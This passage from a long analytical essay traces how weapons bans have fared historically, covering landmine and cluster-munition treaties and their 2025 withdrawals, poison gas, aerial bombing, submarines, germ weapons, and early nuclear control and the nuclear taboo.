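| Stocks destroyed | More than 55 million mines, by 94 states | 1.49 million munitions, by 42 states |
| Recorded casualties in 2025 | 6,929, including those from other explosive remnants of war | 1,063 |
| Major powers outside | United States, Russia, China, India | United States, Russia, China, India |

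The destruction of stockpiles is the clearest achievement, because a government that has destroyed its mines has none ready to lay. Of the 162 members of the Mine Ban Treaty, 157 report that they have no stockpiles left. Thirty-two have cleared all known mined land since 1999, most recently Croatia, in March 2026. Cambodia's prime minister said in 2024 that clearance had cut casualties there from more than 4,300 in 1996 to fewer than 100 a year (TRT World, *UN chief Guterres, Pope Francis call for end of anti-personnel land mines*). Cambodia's long war also ended in 1998, so peace explains part of the decline.

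Worldwide casualties are rising again. The monitors recorded 5,757 in 2023, 6,270 in 2024 and 6,929 in 2025. About half of the 2025 total came from Myanmar and Syria, neither of which has joined the treaty. In Myanmar both the army and the militias fighting it lay mines, and in Syria people have been returning to contaminated land since the fall of the Assad government. Because so much of the harm occurs outside the treaty, the increase is poor evidence that members have stopped complying with it.

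Casualties from cluster munitions more than tripled in a year, from 314 to 1,063. Most were in Ukraine, where both armies use the weapons and neither government has joined the treaty. The monitors also found use by Iran, Myanmar and Thailand, which are not members either. On the available evidence, treaty members have complied with the ban on use.

Outsiders know this much about compliance largely because the campaigners kept working after the treaties passed. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines has published 28 annual editions of its *Landmine Monitor*, which lists users, producers and stockpiles by country. Investigating is easier because mines and unexploded bomblets stay where they fell and can often be photographed.

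### Whether a ban can work without the major powers

Crootof's objection applies to both treaties, since many of the weapons' makers and users have refused to join. Besides the four powers in the table, Pakistan and South Korea have stayed out of the Mine Ban Treaty. India, Pakistan and South Korea all face a hostile neighbour across a disputed or fortified border, where mines are most likely to seem useful.

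The political scientist Adam Bower argues that such treaties can still change how non-members behave. His article *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2015) notes that since the 1990s governments have concluded several major treaties without the United States, China, India or Russia, although prominent theories hold that rules depend on powerful states to create and enforce them. Bower argues that a widely accepted treaty creates expectations that even non-members see disadvantages in ignoring. According to E-International Relations' *Review* of his book on the subject, he found that several non-members had partly adopted the norm against mines and endorsed an eventual complete ban, and that some of them used alternative legal structures to keep limited use of mines permissible.

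American behaviour long seemed to support Bower. The United States joined neither treaty, yet Project Ploughshares wrote in 2021 that the country had not used cluster munitions since the 2003 invasion of Iraq, apart from one attack in Yemen in 2009. But US forces had other ways to do the same jobs, so they gave up little by not using them. How a state acts when the weapon becomes useful again is a better test of the norm.

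The war in Ukraine tested the norm against landmines. The Biden administration had at first aimed to join the mine ban treaty, but in November 2024 it decided to give Ukraine antipersonnel mines to slow the Russian advance. The Trump administration lifted earlier limits on American use in 2025. This change in policy is certain, but the evidence that American forces have since breached the norm is weak. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* quotes the *Landmine Monitor* on visual evidence that they may have scattered mines from the air in Iran in March 2026. The passage refers to antivehicle mines, which the treaty does not ban, and the White House has refused to comment.

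Russia was harder to influence from the start, and it has used mines extensively in Ukraine since 2022. In 2020 Rosert and Sauer wrote that the treaty had almost completely halted the use, production and trade of mines. That no longer holds, at least for use and production. Bower seems to be right that a treaty can influence states that never signed it, but the mine treaty's influence on the United States weakened once mines had an important use. The treaty has had a stronger effect on its members, some of which gave up large stocks.

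### The withdrawals of 2025

In the summer of 2025, five members became the first to give notice that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania did so on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025). All five border Russia or lie close to it. They cited the "security situation in our region", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). In March, Lithuania had also become the first state to leave the cluster munitions treaty.

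A state's withdrawal from the Mine Ban Treaty takes effect after six months, unless the state has gone to war in the meantime. This rule stops governments from leaving when they are most tempted to lay mines, but it also gives a government that fears an invasion a reason to leave before war starts.

Ukraine could not leave the treaty this way because it was already at war. In July 2025 it announced that it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty while it fought Russia. The treaty does not allow suspension, and several members objected. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Ukraine has since made and used antipersonnel mines, including 3D-printed ones and types dropped by drones. Military analysts quoted in The Straits Times' *Landmine casualties globally hit 4-year high as states exit ban treaty* thought that leaving the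 treaty could help Ukraine slow the Russian advance. This is a defensive use, and the 1990s studies of mines' value in attack did not settle how useful they are in defense.

The countries that left the treaty are preparing to rearm. Poland intends to buy almost 15 million antipersonnel mines from its own manufacturers, about a quarter as many as all the treaty's members have destroyed. The National reports that Polish officials have suggested laying mines on the border and supplying allied countries. Finland plans to acquire one million, with production starting in 2028.

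Reciprocity explains much of this. The 1899 declaration on expanding bullets did not require members to show restraint towards an enemy that had not promised the same. The Mine Ban Treaty forbids mines in all circumstances, whoever the enemy is. That suits its humanitarian purpose, since mines are just as dangerous to children whether or not a war is just, but it required Finland and Poland to show the unilateral restraint that Morrow found to be rare. They could accept this while an invasion seemed remote. Russia's attack on Ukraine in 2022 led them to see an invasion as more likely and mines as more valuable.

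Campaigners have found this hard to answer. *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide for which Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic interviewed fourteen of them, reports that public fear has made people more receptive to their governments' security arguments and less interested in protecting civilians. One of its suggestions is to tell governments that a ban keeps a weapon out of an enemy's arsenal. That argument helped persuade militaries to give up blinding lasers. It has little force with the Polish and Finnish governments, because the enemy they have in mind never gave up mines. At least 22 member states and more than 100 Nobel laureates expressed deep concern about the withdrawals, but none of the five governments changed course.

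The way these states left suggests that the treaty still had some influence on them. They gave public notice, waited six months and accepted the criticism, when they could have built up stocks in secret or claimed that their mines fell outside the definition. Ukraine also sought a legal justification, although a poor one. But following the procedure will not protect people from any mines that Poland may later lay.

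Both treaties still function. In September 2026, 74 of the 112 members of the cluster munitions treaty met in Vientiane and adopted a five-year plan of 43 actions, according to VietnamPlus' *Vientiane Action Plan on cluster munitions adopted*. The Marshall Islands and Tonga, which had little use for mines, joined the Mine Ban Treaty in 2025. Lebanon has since joined during a conflict, which is evidence against the idea that governments renounce mines only when they feel safe.

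## Poison gas, germ weapons, bombing and submarines: which rules held

Gas, bombing and submarines show what happens to a norm after the great powers have broken it in a general war, which the landmine treaties are too recent to show. At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, the governments that renounced expanding bullets also restricted two other new weapons, gas shells and explosives dropped from balloons. They rejected a Russian proposal to ban submarines. Within twenty years the great powers had gassed soldiers, bombed cities and torpedoed passenger ships. Nearly all governments have since renounced gas, but those that can afford bombers and submarines have kept them.

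### The gap in the 1899 gas ban

The *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* covered only "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases", not gas released in other ways. Like the declaration on bullets, it applied only to wars among its parties. Nobody had yet developed such a shell. According to Price and Tannenwald's *Norms and Deterrence* (1996), delegates accepted the ban largely because they didn't expect it to matter much.

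France used chemicals first in the First World War. In August 1914 it used tear gas grenades that its police had once tried on bank robbers, but the gas drifted away. Germany fired 3,000 shells filled with an irritant that October and 18,000 tear gas shells in January 1915, also without effect. On 22 April 1915, German soldiers near Ypres in Belgium opened 5,730 cylinders by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine, which burns the lungs, into the French lines. Scharre and Lamberth put the French dead and injured at 6,000.

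When France and Britain protested, Germany replied that the declaration banned only projectiles. This was correct, and the declaration did not cover gas released from cylinders. But Germany had already fired gas shells twice, so the gap served mainly as an excuse, and a better text would probably have changed little. By the spring of 1915 every army wanted a way out of the trenches, and nobody knew whether gas would provide one. Germany also feared that France would use gas first. American newspapers had wrongly reported that the French had a poison gas shell.

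Britain released chlorine at Loos a few months later, and the wind blew some of it back over British troops. Both sides then turned to gas shells, which the declaration plainly forbade, and had fired 66 million of them by the end of the war. Gas killed about 90,000 people, less than 1 per cent of the war's dead.

### How the ban came back in 1925

The officers and experts advising governments after the war saw little point in another ban. In 1920 a League of Nations commission of military men called gas cruel, but no more so than other common weapons, as Zanders recounts in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025). At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, a committee reported that governments could not stop research on gases or restrict chemicals that industry also needed. It thought the only workable rule was to forbid gas attacks on cities. Charles Evans Hughes, the American Secretary of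 State, overrode this advice and pushed through a total ban on use. The ban never took effect, because the same treaty contained rules on submarines that France would not accept.

Politicians had reason to go further than their experts because the public feared gas. Price and Tannenwald trace much of this fear to people who wanted more gas weapons. Chemical companies seeking tariffs and gas officers trying to save their departments exaggerated what new gases could do, especially in the United States and Britain. Opponents of gas then repeated these claims. Lord Robert Cecil, a British politician and one of the League's founders, warned in 1921 that aircraft dropping poison bombs might destroy whole civilian populations. Soldiers could protect themselves against gas better than against most other new weapons, so the claims that helped revive the ban were partly wrong.

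At a conference on the arms trade in Geneva in 1925, the United States proposed to end exports of poison gas. Countries without a chemical industry objected that they would be unable to buy gas while their neighbours could still make it. An Italian general, Alberto de Marinis, argued that a ban on trade was worth little without a ban on use. The conference's lawyers could not agree whether international law already forbade gas. Delegates wrote a separate agreement, barely a page long, not to use gas in war. At Poland's urging, they extended it to "bacteriological methods of warfare".

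The Geneva Protocol was weak even by the standards of its time. It allowed governments to make and store gas, and it had no inspectors. Zanders explains that it is a contract that binds its parties only towards each other. If one side in a war used gas, its enemy could reply with gas. A state could also use gas against a colony, a rebel army or a country that had not joined. France wrote much of this into a reservation when it ratified in 1926, declaring that the rule would not bind it towards any enemy that broke it or whose allies did. Britain and the Soviet Union attached similar terms, according to the list of parties to the *Geneva Protocol* (1925). The United States, which had started the discussion, did not ratify until 1975. NTI's *Geneva Protocol*, a summary by a Washington organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, therefore describes the treaty as in effect a promise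 not to use gas first.

### Why the main powers did not use gas in the Second World War

The British, American, German and Soviet armies each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas, which blisters the skin and lungs, but none made significant use of it in battle against the others. There were a few small incidents in Poland, perhaps accidental. Japan used gas in China. Germany used gas to murder prisoners in its death camps, but not against armies that could retaliate.

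Scharre and Lamberth attribute the restraint to reciprocity and the low military value of gas. By 1939 governments had learned that gas would not decide a campaign, and each expected that using it would only provoke gas attacks on its own side. Scharre and Lamberth think the Geneva Protocol helped governments coordinate but was not the decisive cause.

Richard Price, the political scientist who described grafting, gives more weight to the norm. He and Nina Tannenwald ask why fear of retaliation should have prevented gas attacks but not the firebombing of cities or the sinking of merchant ships, which the enemy could also answer in kind. They answer that forty years of declarations had set gas apart, so that a government using it would knowingly cross a line everyone recognised. Legal and moral disapproval had also discouraged armies from adopting gas as an ordinary weapon, and many were poorly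 prepared to use it when war came. Price and Tannenwald see this lack of preparation, which historians often list as a practical cause of non-use, as partly a result of the norm.

They also dispute that gas was useless. Military staffs assessed it favourably many times, and American troops in the Pacific fought Japanese soldiers dug into caves and tunnels, where gas would have been very effective. They go too far in adding that the United States had no retaliation to fear there, since Japan had gas and was using it in China, although it had little prospect of reaching American cities with it.

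Comparing wars in which the enemy could reply with wars in which it could not helps to separate the explanations.

| | Gas used | Gas not used |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy could reply in kind | First World War | Second World War in Europe |
| Enemy had little or no means to reply | Italy in Ethiopia, 1935–36; Japan in China; Egypt in Yemen, 1960s; Syria's government in its civil war | Korean War; France in Indochina and Algeria; United States in Vietnam, apart from tear gas |

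Except in the First World War, when armies were still learning what gas could do, attackers used it against victims who could not retaliate in kind. Fear of retaliation explains that pattern well, but it doesn't explain why the United States and France held back from lethal gas in Korea, Indochina and Algeria. Gas's low military value might, though commanders in those wars also faced enemies in tunnels and caves, where it would have been useful. The restraint probably came from a combination of fear of retaliation, limited military value and the norm against gas. Gas was useful enough to tempt an army but not to win a war, so the norm had to outweigh only a modest advantage. Britain planned to use gas against dockworkers in captured ports if Germany invaded, which suggests the norm may not have held if national survival had depended on breaking it.

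Restraint that began partly in fear then strengthened the norm. After 1945 people could argue that if the powers had not used gas even in the Second World War, it must be a weapon that decent states do not use. In an interview with Price in BackStory's *Rules of Engagement*, the host summed up Price's account as a dotted line at the start of the twentieth century that had become solid by the start of the twenty-first.

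The ban did not protect everyone equally. Price and Tannenwald note that governments tied it to the idea of "civilised" warfare, and Italy defended its war in Ethiopia by saying that Ethiopians did not deserve the rank of a civilised nation. Britain had made a similar distinction when it wanted expanding bullets for colonial campaigns.

### Bombing: rules that depended on aim

In 1899, delegates banned dropping explosives from balloons for only five years because they were unsure what flight would make possible. The ban expired in September 1905. When governments met again in 1907, aviation had advanced and the great powers were more reluctant to give it up. The governments drafted a renewal to last until a third peace conference, which never took place. Of the great powers, only Britain and the United States ratified it, according to a note on lagen.nu, a Swedish legal site. The short term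 meant that the ban came up for renewal just as armies were starting to see a use for aircraft.

A second rule of 1907 forbade attacks on "undefended" towns by any means. In the first month of the First World War, a German airship bombed Liège in Belgium and killed nine civilians. German air raids on Britain later killed about 1,400 people. In 1923 lawyers drafted detailed rules for bombing, which governments never adopted. The draft allowed airmen to bomb military targets only if they could do so without indiscriminately bombing civilians. Near the front line, it allowed more risk to civilians if the target was important enough.

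Leaders in 1939 nevertheless tried to spare cities. When the war began, President Roosevelt asked the European powers not to bomb civilians, and Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany heavily bombed Poland anyway, arguing that Warsaw had defences and so was not an undefended town. Poland could hardly retaliate. Hitler was far more careful towards Britain, which could, and he kept for himself any decision to bomb civilians in reprisal.

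The restraint between Britain and Germany failed in stages during 1940. In May German bombers killed about 1,000 civilians in Rotterdam, though Allied newspapers reported 30,000 dead. Britain responded by attacking oil works, railways and factories inside German cities. Its orders still named only military targets, but its bombers were so inaccurate that people on the ground could not have told these raids from attacks on civilians. On 24 August several German crews lost their way at night and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, Hitler promised to eradicate British cities, and the Blitz followed, with each side believing that it was responding to the other.

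Scharre and Lamberth blame accident, miscalculation and anger more than any plan. The sequence of events they describe supports this, but both countries were already prepared to escalate. The Royal Air Force in particular had spent the interwar years building long-range bombers, on the theory that attacks on cities would break civilian morale. If the August crews had found their targets, another stray bomb would probably have had the same effect before long.

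### Submarines: rules written for other ships

The old law of war at sea let a warship sink an enemy warship on sight, but protected the crews of merchant ships. A captain had to warn a merchant ship, search it for war supplies and get its crew to safety before he could sink it. A submarine is slow and fragile on the surface, and it has no room for another ship's crew. A submarine captain who followed the law had to surface, which gave up the concealment that made his boat effective and risked the boat itself.

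German submarines mostly kept the rules in the first months of the First World War. Britain made this harder. It had begun arming merchant ships in 1913, and although the government told Parliament the guns were purely defensive, it instructed captains to fire on any submarine that was clearly pursuing them. In February 1915 Germany answered a British blockade by declaring that it would sink merchant ships around the British Isles without warning. The United States proposed that both sides use submarines against merchant ships only to stop and search them. Germany accepted, but Britain refused. In May a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing more than 1,000 people, 128 of them American. American protests led Germany to show some restraint until January 1917, when it abandoned the rules in the hope of breaking the stalemate. The United States entered the war that April.

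At the Washington conference, Britain, which depended on shipping, proposed abolishing submarines. France and other governments refused, saying the fault lay in how Germany had used them. The treaties of 1922, 1930 and 1936 instead repeated the rule that submarines must warn merchant ships and save their crews, although the First World War had shown that they could not do so safely.

On the day Britain declared war in 1939, Hitler ordered his navy to observe the rule on submarine warfare. Britain armed its merchant ships again, and even unarmed ships could now radio a submarine's position to the nearest warship. Germany loosened its orders within weeks. The United States had called unrestricted submarine warfare inhumane in 1915, but it ordered its navy to wage it against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

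### Total bans and partial rules

Gas, bombing and submarines are the main evidence for the claim that total bans hold better in war than partial rules. The economist Thomas Schelling explained why enemies who could not negotiate could easily settle on "no gas". They might have preferred some other limit, such as gas only against soldiers or only in defence, but neither side could have known which one the other had in mind.

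A total ban was also easier to obey. Governments kept gas in central depots, so a junior officer could seldom use it by mistake, and its use on a battlefield would have signalled a decision by senior authorities. Obeying a rule about where bombs could fall depended on every navigator's accuracy each night. Submarine captains had to risk their own crews each time they followed the rule that applied to them.

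But these weapons also differed in military value, which affected the kind of rule they got. Governments had the chance to ban submarines outright in 1899 and 1922 but declined because some of them wanted submarines. States often settle for a partial rule after refusing a total ban, so the partial rule's failure may reflect the weapon's usefulness as much as the rule's complexity. Lena Trabucco, a law scholar writing for the Hoover Institution, argues more broadly that attempts to ban a technology usually collapse once it becomes central to military power.

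The bombing of cities is the best evidence that the form of a rule matters in itself. Scharre and Lamberth judge that city bombing achieved little militarily, and both governments dreaded it, so restraint should have had a fair chance if desirability were all that mattered. But restraint on bombing failed while restraint on gas held, in the same war and between the same enemies. The comparison isn't perfect, because air forces believed in city bombing at the time, but it is closer than most historical comparisons.

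### What the experts failed to foresee

In 1899 many delegates thought submarines would be useful only for defending coasts and would mainly help countries that could not afford large navies. The drafters' rule on gas covered shells but not gas released from cylinders. They correctly feared that aircraft would bomb towns, but their rule for "undefended" places assumed that defences would make a difference. For decades air defences could not keep bombers out, so guns did not in practice make a city any less helpless.

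Forecasters in the 1920s overestimated gas, expecting it to empty cities. Such exaggerated fear can help a ban, and it helped the ban on gas. Underestimating a weapon's usefulness does more damage, because governments sign the rule thinking they are giving up little, then abandon it once they learn what the weapon can do.

Wording can limit the effect of such mistakes. The 1925 Geneva Protocol stopped naming the means of delivery and covered poisonous gases together with "all analogous liquids, materials or devices", which was broad enough to include the nerve agents that German chemists discovered a decade later. Like the laser protocol's reference to a weapon's purpose, this wording still applies when a weapon's design changes. Wording cannot make up for misjudging how useful a weapon will be, however, since no phrase in a submarine treaty could have made merchant shipping a less important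 target.

### Germ weapons: a clear ban that nobody could check

When the Geneva Protocol extended the gas ban to germs, no army had a developed germ weapon. Scientists whom the League consulted in 1923 and 1924 doubted that such a weapon would be much use, because nobody could confine an epidemic to the enemy or stop it when the war ended. They thought further research might change this. Japan spread disease in China during the Second World War, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all developed germ weapons.

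President Richard Nixon renounced germ weapons for the United States on 25 November 1969, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. He ordered the destruction of the American stockpile and limited research to defence. A few months later he extended the ban to toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce. Nixon said that germ weapons had unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences, which was close to the view of the League's scientists. The United States could also rely on nuclear weapons instead to deter an attack, and it had an interest in discrediting a weapon that poorer countries could make cheaply.

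The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. It bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling germ weapons, which goes much further than the Geneva Protocol. The rule is clear and total, and the United States, the leading military power, had already decided it could do without the weapon. But the convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, like the other permanent members, had a veto. Inspection would have been difficult in any case, because a laboratory that makes vaccines uses much of the same equipment as one that makes weapons, and a small stock of germs can grow into a large one in days.

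The Soviet Union was one of the convention's sponsors, but as it joined, it was building a second, larger weapons programme, partly hidden inside Biopreparat, a civilian organisation that employed thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The programme continued into the 1990s. Ken Alibek, one of its senior scientists, wrote after moving to the United States that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement.

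Alibek's remark shows why the lack of inspections mattered. The United States had given up its weapons but could not prove it to a suspicious rival, and Soviet planners could tell themselves that they were only keeping up. A clear line was not enough, because the 1972 convention banned work inside closed laboratories, where neither side could see it. In the Second World War, each side could at least see whether the other had used gas.

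Scharre and Lamberth still rank the convention with the ban on chemical weapons among the most successful weapons bans. This is fair if the test is use, since no member is known to have used germ weapons in a war since 1972. But for two decades it failed to stop development in the Soviet Union, one of the two countries that mattered most. The Soviet government thought it necessary to hide the programme, which is some evidence of a norm, but secrecy also had the practical benefit of keeping other countries from responding in kind.

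### A broken norm can recover

The gas norm faced its worst test since 1918 in the war between Iran and Iraq from 1980 to 1988. Iraq used gas extensively, and Scharre and Lamberth say that Iran did too, although Iraq was by far the larger user. Iraq admitted using gas only in the last year of the war, and then said that it supported the general rule but had a right to defend its territory. Price and Tannenwald compare this with earlier defences of gas. Germany had argued in 1915 that gas was no crueller than artillery, and an American senator opposing the Geneva Protocol had called it kinder than bayonets and shrapnel. No Iraqi official claimed that gas was humane, an argument that by then even a government using gas could no longer make.

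Governments responded slowly, but they strengthened the rule. In 1987 the UN gave its Secretary-General a procedure for investigating alleged attacks, with the Geneva Protocol as its legal basis. A conference in Paris reaffirmed the protocol in 1989. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 then closed most of the gaps in the 1925 protocol. Members may not use chemical weapons "under any circumstances", even in reply to a gas attack, and may not make or keep them. They must declare their stocks and destroy them in front of inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. In 2023 the United States destroyed the last declared stockpile.

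Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention when its government attacked a suburb of Damascus with the nerve agent sarin in August 2013. It had been a party to the Geneva Protocol since 1968, but NTI notes that the protocol implicitly leaves out civil wars. By then people thought the norm covered more than the protocol did. In *The World's Red Line* (2013), Price observed that the attack moved foreign governments, above all the United States, to act when more than 100,000 earlier casualties had not. Under threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the convention within weeks and gave up its declared weapons.

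That October, Price argued in *Taboo or Not Taboo* that the attack was reinforcing the taboo, since both sides in Syria denied using gas and the outcry was widespread. Afterwards, the Syrian government went on using chlorine, and in 2017 UN investigators held it responsible for another sarin attack. The United States responded with missile strikes in 2017 and 2018, but the attacks did not end immediately. The taboo led to the destruction of most of Syria's stockpile, a large gain, but it could not stop a government fighting for survival from using gas. In 2024 the United States also accused Russia of using a choking agent against Ukrainian troops, which Russia denied.

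Each revival of the norm against poison gas built on an earlier failed attempt. Governments justified the treaties of 1922 and 1925 by citing earlier treaties that had condemned gas. Price and Tannenwald think that governments probably would not have agreed on either treaty without the declaration of 1899, which let delegates tell themselves that they were only repeating an existing rule. This is hard to prove, but the wording of the treaties supports it. Armies had also found that they could do without gas, so reviving the rule required little sacrifice from governments.

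The restraint on bombing cities has partly recovered. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions forbids attacks on civilians, including raids that treat a whole city as one target, and guided bombs have made that rule far easier to keep than it would have been in 1940. Scharre and Lamberth are more pessimistic, because governments came to accept large numbers of civilian deaths as collateral damage. The submarine rule fared worst. At Nuremberg in 1946, the judges found that Admiral Karl Dönitz, who had led the German submarine force, had broken it. They did not count the breach when sentencing him, because Britain and the United States had used submarines in much the same way.

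## Nuclear weapons: failed early control and the later taboo on use

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and on Nagasaki three days later. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since, and only nine have them. Governments first attempted far more ambitious controls, negotiating in 1946 over plans to put the whole technology under international ownership. By Collingridge's reasoning, 1946 was an unusually good time to act, because everyone had seen the harm and only one country had the weapon.

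### The plan for international ownership

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly's first resolution created an Atomic Energy Commission to propose ways of eliminating atomic weapons. To prepare the US position for the talks, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who had run a public power agency, turned to consultants led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the design of the bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the resulting plan to its defeat.

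The consultants assumed that inspectors alone could not keep atomic energy peaceful. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the UN, which would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant with a possible military use. Countries could keep ordinary power stations, burning fuel that the authority had "denatured" to make it unusable in bombs, which the consultants wrongly believed was technically possible. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would have most of them if the scheme collapsed. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the report relied more on transparency and American-Soviet cooperation than on immediate punishment.

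President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the American position. Baruch changed the plan before presenting it. On 14 June 1946 he told the commission that it had "to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a rival plan.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
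|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and refineries | The authority owns them | Private industry runs them under licence or inspection | No international ownership |
| American bombs | Handed over at the end of a staged process | Handed over late, after a survey of Soviet resources | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Violations | A balance of plants among countries limits the damage | Swift punishment, with no veto in the Security Council | Each state punishes offenders under its own law; the veto stays |

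These proposals were far more intrusive than anything in the UN Charter. Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why officials took them seriously. Many people expected the next major war to be atomic and to kill millions. The Second World War had discredited ordinary diplomacy, and governments were already building new international institutions. The scientists who had made the bomb also had great prestige and campaigned for control. In Kingdon's terms, the policy window was open only in Washington.

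### Why it failed

Any plan had to proceed in stages, and each stage helped one side more than the other. Henry Wallace, the American Secretary of Commerce, pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, the secrecy of its scientific progress and the secrecy of its uranium resources. Baruch was asking Moscow to give up both before the United States gave up anything. The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* asked why the Americans could go on making bombs through most of the process. The Gromyko Plan had the opposite fault because it required the United States to disarm first.

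A related problem was that proving its compliance through inspection would have endangered the Soviet Union. Inspectors with enough access to rule out a secret Soviet bomb would also have learned where to aim an attack on Soviet plants.

Neither government wanted control enough to take such risks. American forces in Europe were too small to stop a Soviet invasion, so American officials saw the bomb as a necessary deterrent. Many also expected the United States to keep its monopoly for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, wrote that Soviet industry used axle grease where Americans used fine lubricating oils. Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risk, recounts in the magazine Asterisk that American intelligence thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

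Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb after Hiroshima. Gromyko, a Soviet negotiator, wrote forty years later that Stalin would certainly not have given it up. Such a late recollection is weak evidence by itself, but the huge cost of the Soviet programme supports it.

Baruch spent much of his effort on abolishing the Security Council veto. Acheson and others thought this pointless, since if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war without the Council's approval. In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in effect vetoed it.

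Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better policymaking would probably not have saved the plan. They think saving it would have taken something as drastic as Stalin's death in 1945, or rough military equality between the two countries. Their argument is persuasive, though historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones. Without an agreement, some prominent people in the West, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, argued for attacking the Soviet Union before it had the bomb.

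Negotiators later used an idea from the failed effort at control. The Acheson-Lilienthal report had described inspections that would give early warning if a country diverted material to weapons. This idea became part of the system that now checks civilian nuclear plants, according to excerpts from a 2019 study by Rosenthal and Stern in BlueDot's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*.

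### What the Cuban crisis changed

In October 1962 American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy blockaded the island, and for about a week the two governments were close to war. Kennedy later put the odds of war at between one in three and even. The Soviet Union removed the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

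In 1946 American officials were not worried enough about an arms race to make large concessions to avoid one. Tannenwald (2005) writes in *Stigmatizing the Bomb* that the 1962 Cuban missile crisis helped the American and Soviet governments recognise that neither could make itself secure alone. Unlike the bombing of Hiroshima, the crisis frightened the leaders of both rival powers at the same time, and they still had the authority to act afterwards.

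Their first agreement, in June 1963, set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow, because messages during the crisis had taken hours to arrive. In August they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allows underground tests, which instruments abroad could not reliably distinguish from earthquakes. By leaving underground tests out of the ban, the negotiators avoided the dispute over inspections on Soviet soil that had blocked a complete ban.

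Demand for a test ban predated the crisis. Protesters had been calling for one since the mid-1950s, the three governments had suspended tests in 1958, and their diplomats had spent years on drafts. When the crisis made leaders willing to compromise, they already had a proposal. The treaty ended most radioactive fallout, which had alarmed the public, but the arms race continued with underground tests.

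The Cuban Missile Crisis is less closely linked to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT). Ireland had already won UN support for such a treaty in 1961, and the nuclear tests by France in 1960 and China in 1964 gave governments a separate reason to worry about the spread of nuclear weapons. The crisis probably mattered most by making cooperation between Washington and Moscow possible.

### How non-use became a taboo

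Tannenwald defines the nuclear taboo as a shared belief that no state may use nuclear weapons first. The taboo has little support in law. In 1996 the World Court could not decide whether a state might lawfully use nuclear weapons if its survival were at stake. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined.

Nobody could have predicted the taboo from public opinion in 1945, when about 86 per cent of Americans surveyed approved of the atomic bombings. Air forces had already burned cities during the Second World War, and the bomb could be seen as just a more efficient way to do the same. It could also be compared to poison gas, which air forces had not used in the war, suggesting that a government could own a weapon and still treat it as forbidden. When reports of radiation sickness came from Japan, US War Department officials played them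 down, apparently because they feared that people would start to think of the bomb as a kind of poison.

Truman helped set the bomb apart from other weapons. He halted further atomic attacks the day after Nagasaki, and later gave custody of the bombs to a civilian agency, saying that the bomb "isn't a military weapon". In 1948 a UN commission grouped atomic, chemical and biological arms in a new category, "weapons of mass destruction", which gave campaigners a line to defend as clear as "no gas".

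A mass movement against nuclear weapons began after the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1954. Scientists had found strontium-90, a radioactive substance in fallout that can cause cancer, in milk. Marches, petitions and voyages into the test zones followed in North America, Western Europe and Japan. According to Tannenwald, the movement made people think of the bomb less as a large explosive and more like a chemical or biological weapon. Soviet propaganda against the bomb also helped, although the Soviet Union was building nuclear weapons itself.

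The American government resisted this change. In October 1953 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told colleagues that they must "remove the taboo from the use of these weapons". The administration included small nuclear weapons in every service's plans and argued in public that they were ordinary munitions. In December 1954 NATO adopted plans to use them first if the Soviet Union invaded. By 1957 Dulles had admitted that world opinion was not ready for their use, and that the United States would look as ruthless as Germany once had if it used nuclear weapons in a local war.

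States without the bomb kept up the pressure. From 1961, newly independent and non-aligned countries used their majority in the General Assembly to call for a ban on use. Latin American governments agreed on a nuclear-free zone in 1967, and the United States took on its first legal limit on use when it accepted the zone. In 1978 the nuclear powers promised, with conditions, not to use nuclear weapons against NPT members that had none. The United States made such concessions partly to persuade more countries to join the treaty.

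Dulles is the best evidence for Tannenwald's case, because he changed his plans even though he disliked the norm. But he was still weighing the political consequences of breaking it, so for him it was not yet a taboo. In the 1960s, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara and Secretary of State Dean Rusk came closer to treating it as one. They largely regarded using nuclear weapons as unthinkable and let it be known that they would never advise a president to strike first.

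### Deterrence and the survey experiments

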